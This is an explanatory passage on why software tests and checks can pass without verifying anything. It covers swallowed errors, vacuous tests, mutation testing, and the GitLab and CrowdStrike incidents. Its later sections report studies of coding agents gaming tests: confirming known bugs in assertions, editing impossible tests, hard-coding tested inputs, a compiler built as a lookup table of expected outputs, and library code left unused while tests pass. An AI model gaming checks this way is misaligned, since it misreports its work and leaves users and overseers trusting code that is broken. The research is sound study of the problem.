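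Most of this evidence comes from one person. Jeon anonymised the system behind the gate, so outsiders can check the figures only against a snapshot that Jeon made. The LiteLLM and vLLM cases are public, but Jeon found both while looking for this kind of error and submitted both fixes. Nobody recorded how many projects turned out to be clean, so the paper can't establish how common the problem is. It also overstates the significance of its finding that all nine errors led to conclusions stronger than the evidence supported. Jeon was collecting cases of unwarranted confidence, so an overly cautious conclusion was unlikely to be included. The paper still explains convincingly how a gate can pass without checking anything, and the mechanism is easy to reproduce.

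### Errors that a program swallows

The second layer of the gate caught an error, logged a warning and continued. Programmers call this swallowing an error. When something goes wrong, a Python program raises an exception, which normally stops the program with a nonzero exit code. A handler is code that catches the exception and determines what happens next.

Suppose the web shop now looks up each country's tax rate from an outside service:

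```python
def tax_rate(country):
    try:
        return fetch_rate(country)
    except Exception:
        return 0.20
```

If the service is down, the result depends on the last line:

| Handler | What happens when the service is down |
|---|---|
| `pass` | The function returns `None`, and the program may crash later, far from the cause |
| `log.warning("no rate")` | The same, with a line in a log |
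| `return 0.0` | The shop charges no tax |
| `return 0.20` | The shop charges every customer 20%, which is right in some countries |

The last handler is the hardest to notice because the value it makes up is often correct. The shop's test checks that an order of 100 comes to 120, and it passes while the service is down. It would also pass if the web address in `fetch_rate` were misspelled and the function had never worked, because `except Exception` catches nearly every kind of error. A coding agent that runs this test gets the same passing result as a person would.

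Fallbacks are often good design. A news site that can't load the latest forecast can reasonably show this morning's, if it also shows when that forecast was issued. But the tax function's caller can't distinguish a real rate from an invented one. The function could return the rate with its source, or catch only timeouts and let every other error stop the program. For a tax calculation, I would let a timeout stop the order too.

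The best-known evidence on bad error handlers predates coding agents. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in five distributed data systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Incorrect handling of non-fatal errors caused 92% of the catastrophic failures, those in which most or all users lost service or data.

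Many of the mistakes were trivial. A magazine version of the study, *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2015), mentions handlers that were empty or contained only a note such as "TODO". The researchers wrote a program, Aspirator, that looks for such handlers in source code. It found 143 new bugs and bad practices that developers then fixed or confirmed.

The 92% is the share of catastrophes that involved a badly handled error, and it doesn't measure how often bad handling leads to a catastrophe. The sample also includes only failures that users noticed and reported, so the study probably undercounts quiet ones, such as an invented tax rate that nobody questioned.

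### GitLab's backups in January 2017

A warning can also get lost after the program has sent it. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab deleted data from the company's main database server, believing he was working on another machine. He stopped the command after a second or two, but only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained, according to the account GitLab (2017) published the next day.

GitLab had scheduled backups, but when engineers looked for them, they found that the backup job had been producing files of only a few bytes. They suspected that `pg_dump`, the program that copies a PostgreSQL database, was failing because it came from an older version of PostgreSQL than the database. A check that tested only whether a backup file existed would have passed.

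The backup script sent an email whenever it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails after GitLab changed its settings for DMARC, a standard for blocking mail with a forged sender. According to a later account by Voss, this went on for months. The staff expected an email only when a backup failed, so an empty inbox looked the same whether the backups worked or the warnings were being rejected. A daily email reporting the size of the latest backup would have exposed the problem, because people would have noticed when it stopped arriving or when the size fell to a few bytes.

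The engineers' only recent copy was a disk snapshot that one of them had made by hand, for unrelated work, about six hours before the deletion. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the company permanently lost changes made between 17:20 and midnight, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

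## How can a test run and still test nothing?

A test runner counts a test as passed if it finishes without an error, even if the test never compared the result with anything. A skipped job or an empty test run leaves a hint in the log, but a test that checks nothing leaves the same kind of entry as a good test, with a name, a running time and a pass.

Suppose the web shop takes 10% off orders of at least 100:

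```python
def discounted(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

There are several ways to write a test for this function that passes when the discount is wrong.

### Tests that miss a wrong discount

A test may contain no assertion at all:

```python
def test_discount():
    discounted(150)
    discounted(50)
```

This test fails if the function crashes, which is worth something, but it would pass if the function took off 90%.

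An assertion can also be true whatever the function returns:

```python
def test_discount():
    assert (discounted(150) == 135, "wrong discount")
```

A Python assertion written as `assert (x == y, "message")` can't fail, even when `x` and `y` differ. The parentheses turn the comparison and the message into a pair of values, and Python treats any pair as true. Python prints a warning about the line, but the test still passes.

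Test generators sometimes produce such assertions in bulk. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four language models write tests for 895 Java functions, using four methods. One method, a research tool called Panta that generates tests and tries to repair them, produced a placeholder whose only assertion was `assertTrue(true)` in 1,073 of its 3,580 outputs. The researchers excluded these placeholders because they could compile and run, and so would have counted as working tests.

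They also had to allow for tests that catch their own failures. In Python, such a test looks like this:

```python
def test_discount():
    try:
        assert discounted(150) == 135
    except Exception:
        pass
```

A failed assertion raises an exception, the handler swallows it, and the test passes.

Sometimes the assertion is sound but the test never reaches it:

```python
def test_discount():
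    result = discounted(150.0)
    if isinstance(result, int):       # 135.0 is not an int
        assert result == 135
```

The name for this kind of test comes from *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2019). The paper's tool, DrTest, flagged 294 of 19,905 tests in mature projects written in the programming language Pharo. Some had gone unnoticed for at least five years. DrTest also raises some false alarms. *RTj* (2019) describes a similar tool for Java, which found 427 rotten tests. One, from the data-processing system Apache Flink, had its assertions inside an `if` whose condition was always false. Another, from Alibaba's Sentinel project, had its assertion inside a loop over a list that was always empty.

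A mock can also take the place of the code under test. A mock is a stand-in that returns a prepared answer, and programmers normally use one for something slow or expensive, such as a payment service. Here it replaces the discount function itself:

```python
import shop
from unittest.mock import patch

def test_discount():
    with patch("shop.discounted", return_value=135):
        assert shop.discounted(150) == 135
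```

The test compares 135 with 135, and the real function never runs. A mock of an outside service can hide a fault in a less obvious way. If a mock tax service returns 0.2 and the real one returns 20, the test passes, but the shop charges its customers 2,000% tax. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, point out that a passing test with mocks is a guarantee only if the mocks match the real implementations, which may change later.

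Finally, the expected value may come from the program's own output. Suppose a programmer typed 0.1 instead of 0.9, so that the function charges 10% of the price. Somebody runs it, sees 15, and writes:

```python
def test_discount():
    assert discounted(150) == 15
```

If a function is wrong and a test records its current output as the expected result, the test will fail when somebody corrects the function. Recording current output is a reasonable way to protect old code that already works, because the test then reveals any later change in output, but it doesn't show that the code was right in the first place.

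*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that knowingly wrote a test to match a bug. The agent, Codex, was testing a geometry library whose formula for the area of a circle was wrong by a factor of two. Codex noted the error in its reasoning, but wrote a test that required a circle of radius 2 to have an area of 8π instead of 4π. All 104 tests in that run passed. The instructions prohibited changes to the library and told Codex to continue until every test passed, but it could still have left the assertion out.

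The copying can be harder to see if the test calculates its expected value with the program's own code. The blog post *The Test the Agent Wrote That Tests Nothing* describes tests in which both sides of the comparison run the same helper function. If the shop stored its multiplier in a constant, `RATE`, the line `assert discounted(150) == 150 * RATE` would pass for any value of `RATE`.

### What coverage leaves out

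The usual measure of a test suite is line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. The test without assertions calls `discounted` with 150 and 50. The first call runs the discounted branch and the second runs the other, so coverage is 100%.

Coverage exposes some useless tests. The mock above keeps the body of `discounted` from running, and a coverage report will mark those lines as unexecuted unless another test runs them. Measuring coverage of the test files could also reveal rotten green tests, because the unreached assertion would appear as a line that never ran. But most coverage figures describe only the production code, and they show which lines ran without showing whether any test checked the results.

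Mutation testing directly measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is "killed" if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the fraction of compiled mutants that are killed.

Here are four faults in the discount function, with the results for three orders. The last two columns show which faults the tests catch.

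| Planted fault | 150 | 50 | 100 | Assert 135 and 50 | Also assert that 100 gives 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 50 | 90 | – | – |
| `>= 100` becomes `> 100` | 135 | 50 | 100 | missed | caught |
| `>= 100` becomes `<= 100` | 150 | 45 | 90 | caught | caught |
| `0.9` becomes `1.1` | 165 | 50 | 110 | caught | caught |
| `return total` becomes `return 0` | 135 | 0 | 90 | caught | caught |

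The test without assertions catches none of the four. Comparing its two results with 135 and 50 catches three. The survivor gives the right answer for both of those orders and goes wrong only at exactly 100, so it also shows the programmer which case to add. With that case, the test catches all four:

```python
def test_discount():
    assert discounted(150) == 135
    assert discounted(50) == 50
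    assert discounted(100) == 90
```

Line coverage is 100% for all three versions of the test, while the mutation score rises from 0 to 75% and then to 100%.

The always-true assertion, the swallowed failure, the rotten test and the mock would each miss all four faults. The test that swallows its failure compares the right values, but its handler hides the result. A test with a copied expected value can still catch some faults. If the function already multiplies by 0.1, the assertion that 150 gives 15 will catch a reversed comparison or a new multiplier. Mutation testing shows whether tests detect a change from the current behaviour, so a test can score well while confirming a bug that was there from the start.

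### Faults that no test can catch, and the cost of planting them

Some changes to a program make no difference to what it does:

```python
def larger(a, b):
    return a if a > b else b      # mutant: a >= b
```

The two versions differ only when `a` equals `b`, and then both return the same number. Programmers call this an equivalent mutant. No test can catch it, and no program can reliably identify every one, so somebody has to check the mutants that survive the tests. Equivalence can also depend on the inputs. Changing `total >= 100` to `total > 99` makes no difference if the shop charges only whole pounds, but if prices can include pence, it gives a discount to an order of £99.50.

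A mutation score below 100% doesn't prove that the tests have a gap, because some mutants may behave exactly like the original code, and no test can catch those. Comparing two suites on the same mutants is safer, since these equivalent mutants lower both scores.

The other drawback is computing time, because each mutant needs its own test run. If a suite takes one minute, 1,000 mutants take almost 17 hours on one machine. Tools can save time by stopping at the first failing test and skipping tests that never reach the altered line. Teams can also create mutants only in the files that a change modifies. Pasternak and colleagues used at most 120 mutants per project, and their experiments still occupied seven 64-processor machines for about five days.

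A mutation score also depends on what counts as catching a fault. Pasternak and colleagues count any failure, including a crash or a test that hangs, so a test without assertions gets credit whenever a fault crashes the program. Shi and colleagues count a fault as caught only if an assertion, or the test's handling of an expected exception, detects it. A test can also use a mock to check that the shop called the payment service once and with the right amount, but *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) notes that common general-purpose mutation tools don't specifically plant faults in such calls.

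### Do the scores predict real bugs?

Planted faults are small and artificial, so a high score for catching them is useful only if the same tests also catch real bugs. The evidence for this is mixed. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which coverage was only weakly related to how well a suite caught faults once the number of tests was held constant, while suites that caught more planted faults did tend to catch more real ones. But another study, of mostly human-written tests, found that the link between catching planted and real faults can also largely disappear after controlling for the number of tests.

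In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated both lines of research on tests written by language models. They gave 11 models either the buggy or the corrected version of 318 Java methods that had once contained a real bug, and the models wrote 101,123 tests. When the models had seen correct code, coverage and mutation score were useful for comparing one model's tests with another's, and the number of tests made little difference. When they had seen buggy code, coverage no longer reliably indicated whether the tests would expose the bug.

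The researchers didn't calculate mutation scores for the buggy versions because mutation testing has to start with tests that all pass. A test that exposes the existing bug fails from the start, so the procedure would discard the tests that found the bug.

This matters for coding agents, which often write a function and its tests in the same session. No one has yet shown that the function is correct, so a high score for the tests is only weak evidence of whether the code already contains bugs.

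### How good are the tests that agents write?

Pasternak and colleagues at the company Code Metal made the most direct comparison with human tests. They removed the tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and asked three agents to write new ones. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Grok 4.6. The researchers measured coverage and mutation score. They also replaced every function body with a stub that did nothing and counted the tests that still passed, which they call vacuous tests. Most of these are what this reference calls void checks.

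| Average | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 92.6% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 76.2% |
| Mutation score | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Mutation score, projects of 5,000–10,000 lines | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Tests that pass against stubs | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

The agents' tests caught more planted faults than human-written tests did. Their lead shrank in the larger projects, where Codex fell slightly behind, and even those projects are small by commercial standards. Roughly one test in nine passed against code that did nothing. The rate was about the same for people and agents, with an average difference of half a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

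The stub figure is only approximate. It includes some good tests, such as one that correctly expects an empty result for an empty order, because they pass against a stub that returns nothing. It also misses some weak tests, such as one that checks only that the result exists, because they fail against the stub.

The agents' prompt also contained unusually good instructions, which were to avoid tests that assert nothing and to write only assertions that would fail if the behaviour changed. A developer who types "add some tests" may get worse tests.

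To find out where the weak tests came from, the researchers read the records of 675 Codex runs on 225 of the projects. In 75 runs (11.1%), the finished suite kept a faulty expectation. The agent had confirmed behaviour it had identified as wrong, accepted any error that bad input produced, or loosened an assertion until it no longer checked the intended property. In 376 runs (55.7%), the agent didn't try to measure coverage, so it had passing results but no record of which parts of the program the tests missed.

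Codex did a little better with a prompt that included a warning about these habits and an instruction to work out expected results from a specification or an independent calculation. On 41 projects, the mutation score rose from 70.0% to 73.6%, and the share of tests that passed against stubs fell from 3.9% to 3.6%. These figures compare one run with the new prompt to the average of three runs with the old one, so the small drop in tests passing against stubs could easily be chance.

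The agents were less reliable at translating tests than at writing them. They were given 50 C++ projects with human-written tests, plus a Rust version of each program, and asked to rewrite the tests in Rust. In 55% of the projects, the translated suite caught a smaller share of planted faults than the original. A team that moves its software to a new language this way may see every test pass and wrongly assume that the tests still catch as many faults as before.

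*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) measured how well the tests that agents wrote while fixing bugs could catch faults. It used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problem reports, and planted 1,962 faults in the code the agents had changed. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the faults, compared with 45.6% for the old tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests, which the agents couldn't see. The agents' tests added protection, but they still passed with nearly a third of the faults in place.

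These averages hide differences between kinds of result. Shi and colleagues altered the values that Java functions returned and checked whether the tests' assertions detected the changes. Among results that the tests reached, the assertions detected 90% of changes to true-or-false values but 71% of changes to collections, such as lists. They detected only 53 of 163 cases in which a function returned an object with the wrong contents. A typical weak test checks that an order exists without checking its total.

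The tests did worst on error handling. When the researchers emptied the blocks of code that handle exceptions, the tests scored only 10% for detecting the change, with the many blocks they never reached counted as misses. Most of these tests would therefore probably miss a swallowed error like the one that led to a made-up 20% tax rate. The models in this study mostly wrote tests from a prompt, without being able to explore a project as an agent can, so an agent might do better.

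### What shows up in real projects

Studies of public code usually can't run every test, so they rely on features that are easier to count. Hora and Robbes examined 1.2 million commits made in 2025 across 2,168 repositories, including 48,563 that named a coding agent as author or co-author. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. The researchers identified mocks by searching for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and a manual check of 100 commits found the method correct in 94. The method can't distinguish a sensible mock of a payment service from one that replaces the code under test. The higher rate is a reason to look more closely at agents' tests, but it doesn't show that those tests are worse.

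Agents often add tests that don't increase code coverage. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five agents. Among those that changed both code and tests, the agent's tests raised coverage of the changed lines in 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones. Some of the other tests may still be useful, because a new assertion about a line that existing tests already run can catch a fault without raising coverage.

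*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) classified assertions in Python tests as strong if they checked something specific, such as an exact value. It rated 85.4% of agents' assertions as strong, against 88.1% of people's. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the study's program couldn't properly read the plain `assert` statements that pytest users write, and it found assertions in only 1,730 of 24,941 human files. The paper says this invalidates a direct comparison. It also takes agents' higher rate of unrecognised assertions as a sign of misspelled or invented names, even though its definition of "unknown" includes a plain `assert`.

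*Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found more assertions per line in agents' tests than in human ones, but left the question of whether they catch more faults to later mutation testing. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026) counted common signs of poor test design and found no difference large enough to matter between people working with agents and people working alone. Together with the mutation results, these findings make it hard to argue that agents write emptier tests than people do. But agents can write far more tests for the same amount of code. In the Code Metal study, each of Claude Code's tests covered an average of 2.2 lines of the program, compared with 8.5 for a human test, so a reviewer has many more assertions to read.

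### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Tests with real assertions can still fail to check the one case that matters. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million affected devices and reports disruption at hospitals and airlines.

The update contained new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's sensor, the program it runs on each computer, compares such rules with activity on the machine. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company had introduced a new type of rule in February. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

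Nobody noticed, because every rule so far had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor had no need to look up the missing value. A simplified version in Python shows the effect:

```python
values = ["..."] * 20             # the sensor supplies 20 values

def matches(pattern, field):
    return pattern == "*" or pattern == values[field - 1]

matches("*", 21)                  # True, without looking up a value
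matches("pipe", 21)               # error: there is no 21st value
```

On 19 July, one of two new rules had a specific pattern in field 21, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value from beyond the end of the list. Because the sensor is written in C++ and runs partly in the core of Windows, this crashed the whole computer, whereas Python would have stopped with an error message.

Several checks had passed before that:

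| Check | Why it passed |
|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases, run during development and on release builds | Field 21 always contained a wildcard |
| Stress test of the new rule type | The test rule matched any value |
| Earlier rules of this type, already on customers' machines | Field 21 contained a wildcard |
| Validation of the new rules before release | The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |

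The automated tests checked that the rules produced the right data and alerts, and they could have failed for many other reasons, but no result would have revealed whether field 21 worked. The validator's approval was a false success in a stricter sense, because the validator compared the new rules with the written definition, which specified 21 fields, and passed them as fit for a sensor that supplied 20.

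In the Python version, coverage and mutation testing could both have missed the problem because all the fields share one line of code. Tests with specific patterns in fields 1 to 20 would run that line and catch most faults planted in it. The tests lacked an input, and finding it required checking whether each field had ever held anything but a wildcard.

CrowdStrike now tests every field of every rule type with a specific pattern. It also corrected the number of values, made the build compare that number with the definition, and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. The company now tests each new rule instead of relying on the test of the first rule of that type, and releases it to a small group of machines before the rest.

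## How are checks weakened until they pass?

Sometimes a check catches a real fault and somebody changes the check instead of the code. The weakened check used to work, so the project's history contains evidence of the change. CrowdStrike's tests, by contrast, never covered the faulty case.

The web shop's tax function should return 120 for an order of 100, but it returns 100 because somebody left out the tax. The samples below are diffs, the format Git uses to display changes. A minus sign marks a line the change removes, and a plus sign marks a line it adds.

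### Common ways to weaken a check

The simplest way is to delete the failing test or skip it:

```diff
+@pytest.mark.skip(reason="fix later")
 def test_tax():
     assert with_tax(100) == 120
```

Deleting a test is right when the feature it covers is gone, and the same diff should remove the feature's code. If a test can't work on a particular system, it is right to skip it there, and the marker should name that system. If the team knows about a bug but can't fix it yet, `xfail(strict=True)` is better than `skip` because pytest still runs the test and fails the run once the test starts passing, so somebody has to remove the marker.

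A test of a decimal number usually allows a small difference between the result and the expected value. Widening that tolerance can hide a fault:

```diff
-    assert with_tax(19.99) == pytest.approx(23.99, abs=0.01)
+    assert with_tax(19.99) == pytest.approx(23.99, abs=5)
```

Without the tax, the function returns 19.99, which is within £5 of the right answer, so a test with a £5 tolerance passes. Some tolerance is necessary because computers store most decimal fractions approximately. In Python, for example, `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false. But this rounding error is far smaller than a penny, so it can't justify a tolerance of £5.

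Type checkers and linters inspect code without running it, and a comment can silence them:

```diff
-total = with_tax(form["total"])
+total = with_tax(form["total"])  # type: ignore
```

Here the type checker found that a web form supplies text where the function needs a number. The comment hides the message, and a working tax function will crash when it tries to multiply the text by 1.2. Such comments are reasonable when the checker is wrong, for instance because an outside library's type declarations are incorrect. `# type: ignore[arg-type]` hides only one kind of error on one line, while a project-wide setting hides that kind of error throughout the project.

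Lowering a threshold affects the whole project:

```diff
-pytest --cov=shop --cov-fail-under=80
+pytest --cov=shop --cov-fail-under=60
```

The threshold is the minimum line coverage. Coverage can fall for a harmless reason. For example, if tests cover 800 of 1,000 lines of production code and the team deletes 200 covered lines it no longer needs, coverage drops from 80% to 75%. The diff would then show the deletion and a new threshold of 75%. The deletion would not explain a threshold of 60%.

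A change to the CI settings can leave every test intact and stop running some of them:

```diff
-      - run: pytest
+      - run: pytest tests/unit
```

An edit can limit a CI job to the tests in one folder while the job keeps its name and still shows as passing. This is fine if another required job runs the rest. Adding `continue-on-error` or `|| true` keeps all the tests running but stops their failures from blocking anything.

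Finally, somebody can leave the check alone and write code for the exact inputs it uses:

```diff
 def with_tax(total):
+    if total == 100:
+        return 120
     return total
```

A condition is suspicious if its value appears in a test but nowhere in the requirements. Real exceptions to tax rules, such as a lower rate for children's clothes, come from the requirements and apply to a category of goods. Trying another input shows that this function is wrong, since it returns 50 for an order of 50 that should come to 60.

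### When the check really is wrong

Changing a test is the right fix when the test itself is wrong. When OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, one of its examples was a test that imported a function by a specific name. The task description didn't require that name, so many valid solutions failed. OpenAI says tests from open-source pull requests can be too strict in this way because developers write them to validate one change.

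Deleting a failing test is also common and often harmless. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study of six Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them. They usually deleted a test because the code it tested no longer existed.

A reviewer can often tell a correction from a weakening by putting the original fault back and running the changed check. With a tolerance of a penny, the shop's test still fails when the tax is missing, but with a tolerance of £5 it passes, so it can no longer catch that fault.

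This doesn't work when the requirement itself has changed, for example if the government abolished the tax, because the old fault is then the correct behaviour. The reviewer then needs a reason from outside the code, such as a new law or a customer request, rather than the fact that the test was failing.

### Why people and agents do it

Weakening a check is usually quicker than fixing the fault, and the check passes either way. A team with a release due in an hour may quarantine a failing test by moving it to a group that can't block a merge. This is sensible for a flaky test, but an intermittent bug produces the same pattern of failures, and once the test is in quarantine nobody has an urgent reason to investigate. Giving each quarantined test an owner and an expiry date would at least force somebody to look at it again.

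Coding agents often stop once their tests pass. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents typically reported a request as finished when their own tests passed, even when those tests had failed to catch an error.

Failures also determine what an agent works on. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behaviour. The code had changed but the tests had not, and no failure prompted the agents to look at them.

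Training can add to the pressure. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, which in programming are often measured by whether tests pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured what models do when following the task means failing the tests. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and had a model alter the tests to contradict the written task. In the shop's case, the task would still ask for 20% tax, but the tests would contain one of these:

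```python
# one-off: a single wrong value
assert with_tax(100) == 121

# conflicting: no ordinary result satisfies both lines
assert with_tax(100) == 120
assert with_tax(100) == 121
```

Under the main instructions, the models had to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant the model had broken the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

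Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods on the conflicting tasks, including tampering with how the tests evaluated the result. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, they mostly wrote special cases for the tested input.

The researchers call every pass cheating, which is a little harsh when the model edited the test. Changing 121 back to 120 would be the right repair in an ordinary project, although these models were told not to make it. Adding a special case that returns 121 can't be defended this way, because it leaves the test wrong and makes the program wrong too.

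Instructions made a large difference on the short problems and a small one on SWE-bench. An explicit way out helped some models more. The table shows how often models passed the conflicting versions:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
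| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions asked for code that would "pass all tests". Without those words, GPT-5 and o3 both stayed above 85% on LiveCodeBench. The large drop came with the strictest version, which told the models what to do about a flawed test. The option to call a human had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the two OpenAI models.

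Letting the models resubmit after a failure raised their average pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the rate on the conflicting tasks, where a higher rate is worse, from 33% to 38%.

The ImpossibleBench results above are for 2025 models. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's own evaluation, covers two early-2026 models on a set of impossible coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked the tests in 45.0% of cases, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview did so in 37.5%. When the prompt discouraged hacking, the rates fell to 37.5% and 20.0%. The problems may differ from ImpossibleBench's, so the two sets of rates don't form a trend.

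All these rates come from tasks designed to have no honest solution, so they don't measure how often agents weaken checks in everyday work.

### How often agents weaken tests in real projects

The largest comparison, by Milanese and colleagues, covers 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 18,375 showed traces of a coding agent. The researchers compared agent-supported pull requests with human ones of the same size in the same project. In a typical project, for every 100 pull requests of each kind, about 5 to 8 fewer agent-supported ones modified an existing test, and about 1 to 4 fewer deleted one.

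Agent-supported pull requests removed or rewrote an assertion in 14.0% of the tests they modified, about the same as human pull requests (13.9%). The study also counted modified tests that lost every explicit check, the plainest kind of weakening that a program can detect. This happened to 458 of the tests that agent-supported pull requests modified (0.79%) and 1,658 of those that human pull requests modified (0.49%).

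The higher rate for agents is hard to interpret because a few pull requests account for many of the cases. Agents' pull requests removed all of a test's checks clearly more often than people's did in seven projects, and clearly less often in none. Yet by the statistical model's estimate, agents do it far less often than people in a typical project. Some cases may also be harmless, since the researchers didn't check whether the assertions had moved into a shared function. They conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers.

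The method would also miss most of the changes described earlier. A test still has an assertion after someone widens its tolerance or changes its expected value, and adding a special case to the code doesn't change the test at all. Because the study includes only merged pull requests, it leaves out any weakening that led a reviewer to reject the change.

There is even less evidence about CI settings. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 8,031 agent pull requests that touched YAML files, the format most CI services use for settings. CI settings made up 3.25% of the agents' changes. Builds succeeded about equally often whether the agent had changed the CI settings (75.59%) or not (74.87%), and Ghaleb concludes that these changes are as reliable as regular code. But success rates can't establish that, because removing a check also makes a build more likely to succeed.

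A change that weakens checks can look ordinary. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes an agent's pull request that broke the build because its linter didn't work with the project's version of Go. A revision updated the linter, reduced the number of checks it ran, and let the build continue when they failed. The developers called this temporary and planned a full fix. That is defensible, but until the fix is in place, a green build doesn't show whether the remaining lint checks passed.

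### A compiler that looked up its answers

SpecBench measures what happens when agents work towards tests they can see. It contains 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features without adding new requirements. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

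The most extreme result came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex, using GPT-5.2-Codex, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table. The 2,900-line program it wrote as its compiler identified which test program it had received and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

The same run had earlier produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines:

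| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% |

The agent worked inside AIDE, a search program that keeps several versions and continues from the one with the best visible score. This selection rule led AIDE to choose the lookup table, which could happen without anyone intending it.

Deliberate exploits like this one were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

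Zhao and colleagues measure "reward hacking", in which an agent raises its score without achieving the goal, by the difference between the two scores. Severe cases get worse as programs grow, with the 90th-percentile gap widening by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

The label is too broad because an agent can leave a large gap without gaming its tests, since combining features is harder than implementing them one by one. Consistent with this, the study found larger gaps in weaker models. Adding combined tests to the visible set reduced the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 points but increased it by 25 points on the compiler. The gap is better evidence of how much a visible score can overstate a program's quality than of how often agents game their tests.

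### Passing the tests without building the library

An agent can also pass a fair test while building the wrong product. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, a package of code that other programs can call. The 222 tests of the table's behaviour ran against a small demo page that was supposed to use the library, since a table must appear on a page before anyone can click on it.

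Some agents put the behaviour in the demo page itself. In simplified Python:

```python
# demo.py, as requested
from table_library import sort_rows

# demo.py, as some agents delivered it
def sort_rows(rows):
    ...     # the demo sorts the rows without the library
```

Both demos can pass every test. In the second, the library's sorting code never runs, and in some cases the agent hadn't written any.

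The agents were GitHub's Copilot command-line program running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times under three conditions. When they could run the tests, they saw each test's name and result but not its code. The researchers then checked whether the demo used the library for four of the table's features, such as sorting and selecting rows.

| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with an unused or missing part |
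|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, described as an aid and not the goal | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, described as an aid and not the goal | GPT-5.5 | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, with looser instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, with looser instructions | GPT-5.5 | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

Seven of the 12 runs with access left at least one part of the library unused or missing, yet all seven passed 221 or 222 tests. The run that scored 161 had access but never ran the tests. Like the runs without access, it produced a real library with gaps.

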